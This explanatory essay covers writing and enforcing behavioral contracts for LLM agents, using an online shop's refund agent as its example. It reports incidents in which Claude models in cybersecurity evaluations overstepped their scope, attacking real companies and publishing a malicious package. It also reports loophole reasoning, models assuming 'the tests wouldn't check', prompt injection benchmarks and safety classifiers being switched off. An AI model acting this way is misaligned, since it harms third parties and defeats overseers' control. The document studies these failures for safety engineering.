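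Bhardwaj calls the guarantee (p, δ, k)-satisfaction. It applies to a session of a stated length that begins with the preconditions met, and it requires both of the following:

P(all hard rules hold at every step) ≥ p

P(every fall in soft compliance below 1 − δ ends within k steps) ≥ p

Soft compliance is the share of soft rules the agent follows at a given step. Suppose the shop chooses p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. In at least 99% of sessions, the agent must never break a hard rule. In at least 99%, it must also recover within three steps whenever it breaks more than a tenth of the soft rules. With 10,000 tasks a day, this would allow hard violations in 100 of them. If the shop wants at most one such task a day, it needs p = 0.9999.

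The shop still has to test whether the agent meets p, because writing p into the contract does not ensure that it will. The shop also needs other software to supply the facts that the rules refer to. For example, a rule that tone must score above 0.7 is useful only if that software can score tone accurately.

Bhardwaj shows the value of recovery with a simple calculation. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, its chance of complying at all 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it recovers from 95% of violations, the chance that it recovers from every violation is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. Independence is a doubtful assumption for an agent, because the mistake that caused one violation may cause the next. Recovery also can't undo every violation, since an apology may repair the tone of a conversation but won't bring back money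 that went to the wrong person.

### Measuring drift within a session

An agent's behavior can also change gradually during a long session. Bhardwaj measures this with a drift score between 0 and 1:

D(t) = w_c × (weighted share of rules broken) + w_d × (difference from reference actions)

The weights w_c and w_d add up to 1. The second term uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the agent's recent mix of actions with the mix in sessions known to comply. The divergence is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no actions in common. With w_c = 0.7 and w_d = 0.3, an agent that is breaking a fifth of its rules and has a divergence of 0.05 gets a drift score of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.155.

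The second term could give early warning, because an agent's mix of actions may change before the agent breaks a rule. But the mix also changes when customers ask for different things. A batch of faulty kettles would raise the shop's drift score even if the agent handled every refund correctly.

To set a limit on drift, Bhardwaj models it with an equation from physics, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process:

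dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts without correction, γ is the strength of the correction, and the last term adds random noise. Drift stops growing on average when α = γD, so its long-run average is α/γ. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2 per step, the average is 0.1.

This limit depends on the equation being right. It assumes a constant tendency to drift, correction in proportion to the drift, noise of a particular kind, and a session long enough for drift to settle. Bhardwaj also emphasizes the condition γ > α, which guarantees an average below 1. The drift score can never exceed 1, so that condition alone is no use to a deployer. A useful limit requires estimates of α and γ for the specific agent.

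### What the recovery experiments found

Bhardwaj tested the scheme in 1,980 sessions, using a contract for a financial adviser and ten tasks such as planning for retirement. The main experiment tested seven models in six-turn conversations. In half the sessions, the model received the contract's rules and a monitor could prompt it to correct soft violations. In the other half, it received only the task and its context. GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven, judged the replies against 12 rules. The model calls for all the experiments cost about $15.

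Models given the contract averaged 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session, compared with 0.0 to 0.3 for models without it. The same evaluator checked both groups, so this difference is poor evidence for what Bhardwaj calls a "transparency effect", in which contracts reveal violations that would otherwise stay invisible. A better explanation is that receiving the rules changed how the models replied, or that the evaluation treated the two groups differently.

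On average, agents kept 97.3% of the hard rules with the contract and 96.1% without it. These percentages are not estimates of p. With the contract, Mistral Large 3 kept 88.2% of the hard rules but still averaged more than four hard violations per session, while the guarantee allows none.

In sessions of twelve turns, recovery succeeded every time for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, half the time for Llama 3.3 70B, and 17% of the time for Mistral Large 3. Drift averaged 0.139 but rose in the second half of the sessions, so twelve turns may have been too few to show where it settles. Bhardwaj reports no drift scores for the sessions without contracts, so it is unclear whether the contract reduced drift.

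Another experiment removed parts of the contract to see which mattered. For each of four models, the average drift score was identical to three decimal places across all five versions of the contract. That would be surprising if, as Bhardwaj reports, each version ran in separate sessions.

Bhardwaj also built a benchmark of 200 artificial trajectories, and the monitor found every labeled violation. The labels and the monitor follow the same specification, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that the benchmark tests whether the software is consistent, not whether it detects bad behavior in a live agent. In the experiments, words such as "prohibited" in the contract triggered the cloud provider's standard content filter, which blocked 40–60% of legitimate conversations until Bhardwaj switched to a less strict filter.

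### Writing a refund rule in temporal logic

Rules about the order of actions need a language that can express "before" and "after". *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses temporal logic for this in a system called ContrAgent. Each contract has an assumption, which states what the agent's surroundings must provide, and a guarantee, which states what the agent must do if they provide it. This is much like Jackson's distinction between environment assertion and specification.

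Temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary statements. G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "at the next action", and p U q means that p holds until q becomes true. The symbols ¬ and ∨ mean "not" and "or".

Take the rule "no refund above 100 euros before an approval". Staff record an approval in the order system, and the agent sees it by looking up the order. Two statements are enough:

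- **r:** the agent calls the refund tool for more than 100 euros.
- **a:** an order look-up returns a record with an approval.

The guarantee is then:

(¬r U a) ∨ G ¬r

In words, the agent either makes no large refund until it sees an approval or makes none at all. Without the second option, every task with no approval would violate the rule, including all 6,000 daily questions about order status. The contract has no assumption, so the rule always applies.

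While a task is unfinished, later actions may change whether a formula holds, so ContrAgent gives the formula one of four verdicts instead of just "true" or "false". The formula is permanently satisfied if nothing the agent does later can violate it, and permanently violated if nothing the agent does later can make it hold. Otherwise it is currently satisfied or currently violated, depending on whether it would hold if the task ended now.

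In the table, a customer has returned a coffee machine that cost 140 euros. One agent follows the rule and the other does not.

| Agent | Action | r | a | Verdict on the formula | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1. Looks up the order and sees no approval | False | False | Currently satisfied | ACTIVE |
| Compliant | 2. Emails the staff for approval | False | False | Currently satisfied | ACTIVE |
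| Compliant | 3. Looks up the order and sees an approval | False | True | Permanently satisfied | ACTIVE |
| Compliant | 4. Refunds 140 euros | True | False | Permanently satisfied | ACTIVE |
| Compliant | 5. Emails the customer | False | False | Permanently satisfied | ACTIVE |
| Violating | 1. Looks up the order and sees no approval | False | False | Currently satisfied | ACTIVE |
| Violating | 2. Refunds 140 euros | True | False | Permanently violated | FAIL |

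In the compliant agent's fourth step, a is false because the action is not a look-up. This doesn't affect the verdict, since the approval appeared one step earlier. For the violating agent, an approval after the refund would come too late to change the verdict.

When ContrAgent runs live, it checks the refund call before the payment service receives it. It blocks the call, removes it from the monitored record and tells the agent what to do first, so the agent can still ask for approval and finish the task. ContrAgent can also apply the same contract to a saved trajectory, but only after the shop has paid the refund.

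The formula limits each refund but not their total, so it allows two refunds of 90 euros. To close this gap, r should refer to the total refunded in the task, and that total has to carry over if the agent splits the refund between two conversations. The formula also allows any number of later refunds, of any size, after a single approval. A stricter version would match each refund with the order and amount that the staff approved.

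### Unfinished duties and broken assumptions

A contract can also require something to happen later. The shop might require an email to the customer after every refund, written G(refund → F email). Once the agent has issued a refund, this formula is currently violated, but the agent can still satisfy it by sending the email. The contract stays ACTIVE until the email goes out or the task ends, and becomes FAIL if the task ends without an email.

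Suppose this contract also assumes that the email service never returns an error. If the service does return one, the assumption is permanently violated and the contract becomes IDLE. That tells the shop to investigate the email service before blaming the agent. The full rule for an unfinished task is as follows:

- **IDLE:** the assumption is permanently violated.
- **FAIL:** the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption is not.
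- **ACTIVE:** neither of these applies.

When a task ends, ContrAgent makes the verdicts final, and a contract that is still ACTIVE has not failed.

Assumptions help only if the monitor can detect when they fail. When the courier marks parcels as received too early, the false record looks the same as a true one, so no contract becomes IDLE. Assumptions also weaken a contract, because the guarantee no longer binds the agent once they fail, so the shop is better off with no assumption in the refund limit's contract.

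### How the temporal contracts performed

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks built by other researchers. The system started from open-source software made by Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work.

The test closest to the shop was SOPBench, which gives customer-service agents explicit procedures in seven settings, including a bank and an online market. The procedures permit only some of the tasks. The researchers used 40 tasks per setting with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model.

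| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Typical extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

The contracts blocked nearly all the forbidden tasks and, unlike the other methods, did not make the agent refuse legitimate work. But the researchers compiled the contracts from procedures that SOPBench supplies in a structured form. A shop with a ten-page returns policy would first have to translate its prose into formulas. ContrAgent can use a language model to draft the formulas and then translate them back into English for a person to review. The researchers reviewed their contracts this way and leave the accuracy of fully automatic translation to later work.

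ContrAgent did less well on saved SOPBench trajectories from 23 models, where it caught about 75% of the unsafe trajectories. For 19 of the models, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe trajectories. Perfect information about the most influential fact raised the share it caught by only 0.3 percentage points. Most misses came from rules missing from the contracts.

On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its alarms were correct. The unsafe records it missed mostly depended on the meaning of the text. On AgentDojo, which hides an attacker's instructions in the material an agent reads, ContrAgent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. It had the same difficulty there. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call, for example because the attack appeared in the agent's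 written answer.

The fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, normally scores only the final state of a database. The researchers added 37 rules from its written policies and checked 4,464 trajectories against them. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, reached the correct result in all four attempts on 25–60% of tasks, depending on the setting, but on each of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt.

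One rule accounts for most of these violations. The policies forbid sending the user text and calling a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97–99% of the trajectories that reached the correct result. When the rule is excluded, the share of tasks it completed without violations in all four attempts rises from zero to between 19% and 59%. A company that counted every violation equally could focus on message formatting and overlook an unapproved refund.

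### Combining rules from several authors

The shop, its payment service and its software vendor may each have rules for the same action. Kaul and colleagues propose AgentBound, a system that combines three sources. Delegated authorization sets what the agent may access, and the owner's "behavioral constitution" specifies how the owner wants it to act. A "site action contract" describes what the action does on the service that receives it, including whether anyone can reverse it.

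Each source can permit an action, send it for review or deny it, and the most restrictive decision applies. Suppose the payment service authorizes refunds up to 5,000 euros, but the shop's constitution requires a review above 100. A member of staff must then review a 140-euro refund. If the payment service had denied the refund, staff approval could not override the denial.

AgentBound also produces a signed receipt for each decision, showing which version of each rule applied. If a customer disputes a refund six months later, an auditor can rerun the decision under the rules in force at the time. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for the system but have not yet published results from it.

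### Blocking actions and judging purpose

The best argument for enforcing limits in software is that it doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. If a checkpoint blocks every unapproved refund above 100 euros, a customer can talk the agent into attempting one, but the payment won't go through. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the SOPBench test with a weaker model, the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

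This protection works only if the agent cannot bypass the checkpoint, the checkpoint receives accurate information, and the rule is right. A program will enforce a badly written limit as reliably as a good one, and customers with legitimate requests will suffer.

Purpose is much harder to enforce. "Help customers with their own orders" does not translate into a list of tool calls, because the agent uses the same look-up tool to help a customer and to help someone snooping on a neighbor. *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, describes one way to test such a statement. The company's open-source tool, AgentTrust, reads an agent's description of its own abilities and generates three kinds of request: those within the described scope, those clearly outside it, and those that fall just outside it but resemble requests within it.

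For the shop, these could be "Where is my parcel?", "Book me a flight" and "Has my sister's parcel arrived?" Red Hat finds that violations cluster around the third kind, where a forbidden request shares words with permitted ones, though it gives no rates. A test set of only obvious cases would miss most violations.

AgentTrust uses a language model to grade the agent's reply and, where possible, also examines its tool calls. Red Hat describes one pattern in which an agent uses a tool it never declared and then politely refuses the request, a reply that would earn a high score on its own. In another pattern, an agent asked for the weather in Tokyo gives general information about the climate without looking anything up.

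The tool calls don't establish whether a request served the agent's purpose, so the grader still has to decide. Red Hat acknowledges that a language model judging another may share its weaknesses, and that an agent could learn to write replies that score well without complying. Song addresses this by comparing the grader's decisions with those of human experts and using code for every safety rule.

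The shop can also give the grader less to decide. One of Song's example contracts requires the agent to cite the policy rule or record behind each claim. If the shop's agent invents a returns policy, it must either omit the citation, which a program can detect, or cite a real rule that doesn't support the claim. The grader only has to compare one sentence with one rule, which is easier than judging the whole conversation. It can still get the comparison wrong.

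## Errors people make when they state expected behavior

To write the shop's contract, people have to think of each rule, put it into words and estimate how often each kind of task occurs. A mistake in any of these steps is an elicitation error. The table sorts these errors into five classes.

| Error | Example at the shop | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No rule limits the total refunded on one order | The authors picture a customer who gets a single refund |
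| False statement about the surroundings | "The refund tool rejects anything above 100 euros", when it accepts 5,000 | Someone describes the intended settings without checking the real ones |
| Vagueness | "Ask the staff about unusual refunds" | The author knows which refunds are unusual and forgets that the agent doesn't |
| Wrong frequency | Account changes are 10% of the work, not 3% | The shop files each conversation under its opening question |
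| Limit drawn too tight | At most five look-ups per task | The authors forget customers who are waiting for eleven parcels |

Omissions let harmful trajectories pass as normal, and limits that are too tight cause acceptable ones to be flagged. A vague rule can cause either problem, depending on how the reader interprets it. A wrong frequency estimate breaks no rule, but it leads the shop to expect too many or too few failures. Monitoring software won't reveal these errors by itself, because it checks trajectories against the envelope as written, even if that envelope doesn't match what the shop wanted.

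### Four evaluations with no stated scope

The best-documented cases of omission, false statements and vagueness come from AI testing. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during four cybersecurity evaluations. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments, which a misconfiguration left connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

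| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the model did outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag | Attacked a real company with almost the same name, downloaded user records and deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It read that a user at the fictional company would install a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it |
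| An internal research model | It could not reach its target | Scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | Broke into an outside machine, collected passwords and changed settings |

All four prompts stated that the model had no internet access. Anthropic reported in a longer assessment in September 2026 that none of them specified which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag. This omission was dangerous because the model did have internet access. If the connection had been closed, as both companies believed, the missing scope would have mattered much less, because the model could not have reached anyone else's machines.

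In Jackson's terms, "you have no internet access" is indicative. It describes the environment, so it gives the model no guidance if it turns out to be false. "Do not access the internet" is optative and applies whether or not the connection is open. The shop would make the same mistake if it told its agent that the refund tool rejects large payments. If the agent tried a large payment and it went through, the agent would have broken no rule.

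The false statement also gave the models a reason to dismiss evidence that a system was real. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that PyPI's bot protection looked like the real internet and that a real upload would be an attack, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated and continued. Anthropic later showed the outputs from this run, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model, which classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified them as such in about 1% of cases.

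People can disagree about how much the prompts were to blame. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had been given false information. By September, it had concluded that the models had also interpreted the evidence in a biased way and been reckless. These explanations can both be true, since the prompt supplied a false premise and Mythos 5 kept relying on it long after the evidence weighed against it.

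### Would a stated scope have helped?

Anthropic tested this by restarting the models from points in the saved transcripts with the text slightly changed. Adding a business's registration record, to make the target look more real, had almost no effect on Opus 4.7, which acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 was already treating the company as real. It also acted as if it had permission, and nobody had told it that it didn't.

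Mythos 5 responded to a reminder of the scope too, but the effect wore off quickly. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when the reminder was one turn old and 40% when it was three turns old. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a sentence at the top of the prompt might have had little effect by the end. But these replays began when the model was already well into its plan, and a clear scope at the start might have kept it from forming the plan.

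Later simulations suggest that stating a scope is not enough. Anthropic built exercises that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the simulation software actively pushed the models toward bad behavior. In every harmful run, the model also said, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. Still, a deployer should not assume that an agent will keep to a clear limit in its prompt, so the refund limit belongs in the payment software as well.

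### Names, loopholes and untested combinations

The Opus 4.7 incident also involved vagueness. The exercise identified its target by a company name, and a real company had nearly the same one. When asked during the attack whether it was authorized, the model answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it had no permission. A list of network addresses would have made this mistake less likely. The shop has the same problem if it lets the agent identify customers by name, since two may be called Anna Schmidt.

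Vague wording is riskier when the agent is looking for a way to finish a task. In one of Anthropic's stress tests, a model argued that publishing a package to a registry wasn't really attacking the registry. In Mythos 5's training, a classifier flagged roughly 2–3% of episodes for reasoning that bent a rule toward a convenient conclusion. In 12.7% of the flagged cases, the model argued that a shortcut fell within the letter of the rules. The most common pattern, at 42.1%, was to reason that the tests wouldn't check. So "ask the staff about unusual refunds" is a poor rule partly because an agent under pressure to close a case can decide that the refund is not unusual.

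Anthropic's earlier tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution in scope. Combinations like this are easy to miss because testers usually list conditions one at a time. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, but a team that has tested each condition separately may feel it has covered every combination. Anthropic has since made such exercises a standard part of its pre-release testing.

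### The rules Anthropic set for its partners

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices for every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Three of them concern how to specify the task:

- **State the scope in every prompt.** The prompt should say what is in and out of scope, including the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries.
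- **Phrase limits as instructions.** Partners should write "You should not access the internet" and not "You do not have internet access".
- **Confirm that the task can be solved in principle.** When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way, which makes them more likely to leave the intended scope.

Even with an instruction in place, partners also have to verify the network settings before every evaluation and give the scope to whatever monitors the run. The best arrangement is a closed network connection plus a rule that still applies if someone leaves the connection open.

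The rules match the errors well, but the evidence for them varies. The replays support stating the scope. They support the change in phrasing less directly, because they added new messages to a run in progress and did not rewrite the original prompt. The incidents are suggestive evidence for the rule on solvable tasks. Three of the models went outside after failing to reach their targets or to find the flag there, but Anthropic isn't sure whether the Mythos 5 exercise had an intended solution involving the package.

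A task can become impossible after the agent starts it. In the Opus 4.6 incident, the exercise may have been solvable until the model gave another machine's address to its own target and cut the target off. The model recognized the problem and tried to abort, but a fault in the test software stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. A working way to stop might have helped, but checking beforehand that the exercise was solvable would not have. Similarly, the shop's agent may be unable to refund an expired card with the tools it has. The contract should specify what the agent does then, and someone should test that the handover to staff works.

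### What a wrong frequency costs

Suppose the shop built its profile by filing each conversation under the customer's opening question. Many customers ask where a parcel is, learn that it hasn't left the warehouse and then ask to change the delivery address. The shop counted these conversations as questions about order status. If it had counted by the work the agent had to do, account changes would have been 10% of tasks and order status only 53%. Zhao warns about this kind of ambiguity and says that an assessment has to define where a task begins and ends, and how to count tasks that a customer abandons or the agent escalates.

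| Task type | Assumed share | Actual share | Failure rate | Change in failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 60% | 53% | 0.1% | −0.7 |
| Returns | 25% | 25% | 0.4% | 0 |
| Refunds | 12% | 12% | 1% | 0 |
| Account changes | 3% | 10% | 5% | +35 |
| All tasks | 100% | 100% | | +34.3 |

The agent's failure probability is therefore 0.77% and not 0.43%, or 77 failures a day where the shop expected 43. The agent is no worse than it was in testing. The general rule follows from subtracting one weighted average from the other:

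Error in failure probability = Σ (actual share − assumed share) × failure rate

Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so the differences between them add up to zero. If every type of task had the same failure rate, even a completely wrong mix would not affect the total. The error in the total depends on how much the failure rates differ between the tasks that the shop confused. If the missing 7% had been returns, the error would have been 7% × (0.4% − 0.1%), or about two failures a day.

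By the same rule, the error can't exceed the share of tasks in the wrong category multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates. Here the maximum is 7% × 4.9% = 0.343%. The shop's error equaled this maximum because the shop confused its most reliable type of task with its least reliable one.

Errors in the assumed share of each task can also cancel out. Suppose account changes are really 4% of tasks, refunds 6.6% and order status 64.4%. The overall failure rate stays at 0.43%, but the shop would have 20 failed account changes a day instead of 15, and about 7 failed refunds instead of 12. If a parcel sent to the wrong address costs more than a failed refund, the shop is worse off with the same failure rate.

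All of this assumes that the failure rate for each type of task is right. If the uncounted address changes are harder than the ones the shop tested, the 5% failure rate is wrong too, and correcting the mix of tasks will not fix the estimate.

*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes one remedy, which is to use a sensitivity analysis to find the parts of the profile that are most sensitive to change and then test those parts more. The shop would add tests for account changes. If these let its engineers cut the failure rate there from 5% to 1%, the same miscount would add about 6 failures a day instead of 34.

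### Studies of profile errors

Reliability engineers studied this problem in the 1990s. Musa (1994), in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*, addressed its effect on failure rates in the field. Others looked at reliability-growth models, which predict a program's future reliability from the failures that occur while engineers test and repair it.

Two of these studies seem to disagree. In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego generated artificial programs, introduced errors into the programs' profiles and applied four growth models. The error in the reliability estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. In *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996) used a software system whose faults they already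 knew, so they could compare each prediction with the truth. They found that profile errors did not heavily affect the predictions, though this depended on how accurately the system had been tested.

The shop's formula suggests how both could be right. Thorough testing brings all the failure rates close to zero, so they differ little and a wrong mix has little effect. With less testing, the differences remain, and a wrong mix has more effect. The formula is linear only while the failure rates stay fixed. During development, engineers also use the profile to decide which parts of the program to test and repair, so a wrong profile changes the failure rates as well as the weights.

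*Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing Process* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2013) gives a small example of this second effect. A program has two modules, one with 40 defects and one with 25, and the tester has time for 40 tests. Users call each module half the time, but the tester knows only that the first module's share of calls is between 48% and 62%. The best testing plan for the true share gives an expected reliability of 0.4809, and a plan based on a wrong share gives less.

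| Share the tester assumes | Reliability lost |
|---|---|
| 48% | 0.06% |
| 50% (correct) | 0 |
| 54% | 0.36% |
| 56% | 0.67% |
| 58% | 1.30% |
| 62% | 3.38% |

Doubling the mistake from 6 percentage points to 12 makes the loss five times as large. A tester can instead use a robust plan, which does as well as possible under the worst share in the range. It loses 0.815% here, which is much better than assuming 62% but worse than any guess in the table up to 56%. A robust plan protects against a bad guess, so a tester who has good records may not need it.

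Testers who ignore how software will be used can lose more reliability than those who misjudge it. In another of Cao and colleagues' examples, a tester who tries to remove as many defects as possible, wherever they are, reaches an expected reliability of 0.472, compared with 0.538 for a tester who aims for reliability in use. Both examples use invented numbers and assume that the tester knows how many defects each module contains, so the sizes of the losses don't carry over to real projects. The examples are still consistent with Musa's view that a profile with errors is far better than none.

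The shop can use a range without the mathematics. If it thinks account changes could be from 2% to 10% of tasks, with order-status questions making up most of the difference, it should calculate the failure rate at 10% as well as at its best guess. A shop that can tolerate a failure rate of 0.6% would launch on the best-guess estimate of 0.43%, but should hesitate if it also saw that the rate at 10% is 0.77%.

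### Limits drawn too tight

People tend to drop a limit that blocks legitimate work. Anthropic releases its models with classifiers that block cyberattacks, but leaves the classifiers out of its cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much there. When Anthropic ran them on the transcripts of three of the incidents, the opening instructions alone triggered them, because those instructions describe an attack.

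The classifiers suited their original purpose but were too strict for an exercise in which the assigned task is to attack a machine. Switching them off left the evaluations relying largely on a network connection that was supposed to be closed. A narrower limit, such as blocking attacks on any machine not on an approved list, would have allowed the exercise and still protected everyone else. Bhardwaj made a similar choice by switching to a less strict content filter.

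The shop could make the same mistake with its limit of five look-ups. If the limit blocks every customer with six parcels, somebody will probably remove it during the first busy week, and then nothing will stop an agent from searching through hundreds of orders. A limit of 30 would in theory catch fewer odd searches, but it is more likely to still be in place in December.

### How well people predict a model's behavior

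People who write an envelope have to guess where the agent will go wrong, and they generalize from what they have seen it do. If it writes a graceful apology, they may expect it to add up two refunds correctly. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people changed their expectations about one question after seeing a model answer another correctly or incorrectly. People generalized in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them on the wrong questions. The models are now long out of date, but people can still trust a better model more than they should on a particular task.

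Developers have far more information than the shop does, and they misjudge their models too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle and giving up, and one without. In tests before release, the second version was slightly worse aligned, but within the variation the company was used to. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. In the later simulations, 82% of its runs were severely harmful, compared with 12–39% for the seven other models. Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

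Asking an agent how it would behave is not a reliable substitute for testing it. Anthropic replayed a Mythos 5 run from the point where the model was about to commit to uploading its package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model's output stated that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. If the shop asks its agent whether it would ever split a refund to avoid approval, a "no" is weak evidence until the shop has tested the agent with a 180-euro refund and a slow approver.

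### Testing the remedies

Structured elicitation is a method for getting better estimates from a group. Each person first writes down a low, a high and a best estimate alone. The group then discusses why the answers differ, and everyone revises their own figures in private. Writing first keeps the most senior person from setting everyone else's number. Suppose three members of the shop's staff put account changes at 2%, 4% and 9% of tasks. The disagreement is more useful than the 5% average, because discussing it might reveal that the third person answers the phone when address changes go wrong. The method works best for estimating frequencies, but it can't produce an estimate for a kind of task that nobody has thought of.

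Having several people write the envelope independently should reduce omissions, but only to the extent that they overlook different things. If each of three authors has a 30% chance of forgetting a rule, and they forget independently, the chance that all three forget it is 2.7%. If half of that 30% comes from a source they share, such as a refund procedure that omits the rule, the chance is at least 15%. Two organizations were involved in the Anthropic evaluations, and neither knew that the internet connection was open. A second author with different information helps more, for example someone from the warehouse who knows when the courier scans parcels.

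A language model can be a cheap additional author of the rules, as in Xiao and colleagues' system. But a model that reads only the shop's returns policy will omit any rule the policy omits, and missing rules caused most of that system's misses. If the same model drafts the rules and runs the agent, it may also misread a vague sentence the same way both times. The shop will probably get more from asking a model to look for faults in a draft than from asking it to write one.

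Asking for counterexamples looks like the most useful remedy for the errors in Anthropic's prompts. To find omissions and loopholes, reviewers try to describe a trajectory that follows every rule but would still horrify the shop's owner, such as the two 90-euro refunds. To find limits that are too tight, they look for a trajectory that breaks a rule but would bother nobody, such as eleven look-ups for eleven parcels.

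The reviewer assumes that each statement about the agent's surroundings is false and asks what the agent would then be allowed to do. Doing this for "you have no internet access" would have revealed the missing scope in a minute or two, since the rest of the prompt didn't limit where the agent could search. Anthropic now requires partners to run a practical version of this test before an evaluation. The model tries to break out of the closed environment under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

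The shop can check for vagueness by having two members of staff separately apply each rule to the same 50 trajectories. If they disagree on 15 of the 50 about whether a refund was "unusual", the rule needs a numerical threshold. Agreement is weaker evidence that a rule is clear, because two colleagues may share an understanding that nobody has given the agent.

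## Deriving expected behavior from records and simulation

Because people forget rules and misjudge how often things happen, a deployer may prefer to start from records. Software can search old trajectories for patterns and turn them into rules. A developer can also replay old requests to a new model and count how often it misbehaves.

### Mining rules from logs

Programmers seldom write formal rules for how to use their code, so *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) proposed inferring the rules from running programs. The tool recorded programs' calls to a software library and summarized them as a state machine, a map of which steps may follow which. It dropped steps that programs rarely took, and a person could then inspect the result. The method assumes that working programs do the right thing most of the time ("Common behavior is correct behavior," in the maxim on the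 project's web page, *Specification Mining*).

Agent logs suit the method because an agent has few tools. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built state machines from twelve public collections of agent trajectories, and the largest machine had 43 states. They reduced each trajectory to a list of activities, such as "customer message, look-up, refund, email". Each activity became a state, with an arrow to every activity that came directly after it. They then removed arrows for transitions that occurred only once, unless a state had no other way out.

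The rarest step determines how many trajectories this takes. If a map has r arrows and each occurs in at least a share p of trajectories, then (1/p) × ln(r/0.05) independent trajectories give a 95% chance of seeing every arrow. If there are 20 arrows and the rarest occurs in one task in 10,000, that is 10,000 × ln(400), or about 60,000 tasks, which the shop handles in six days.

But such a map can't express the shop's refund rule. Each state records only the latest activity, so the map treats a refund after a look-up the same way whether or not the look-up showed an approval. The map also reveals little about any particular model. On a set of customer-service tasks, one map built from four models' trajectories fitted all four perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of steps more than the model does.

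Other systems also learn limits on what an agent passes to each tool. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) ran each of two applications on 60 ordinary inputs and derived rules for the order of tool calls, the format of inputs and quantities such as processing time. The rules caught 18 of 20 violations but wrongly blocked 8 of 80 legitimate runs. At the shop, that rate would block 1,000 tasks a day. Half of the wrongly blocked runs were unusually long or slow, and the others followed sequences that hadn't come up during learning. A learned limit can also result from chance in the sample. One rule let an agent read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, the earliest and latest times in its log.

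### When the log contains misbehavior

A miner learns whatever misbehavior the log contains, and removing rare patterns can make this worse. Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,200 daily refunds are above 100 euros, and the agent asks for approval for 40 of these and splits the payment for the other 60. To remove noise, the miner ignores any pattern found in fewer than 0.5% of tasks, or 50 a day. It will then record splitting as normal behavior and discard the requests for approval.

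Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens during the learning period and suggest removing rare inputs with a threshold or by hand. A threshold helps remove rare misbehavior, but it also removes rare legitimate tasks and misses frequent misbehavior.

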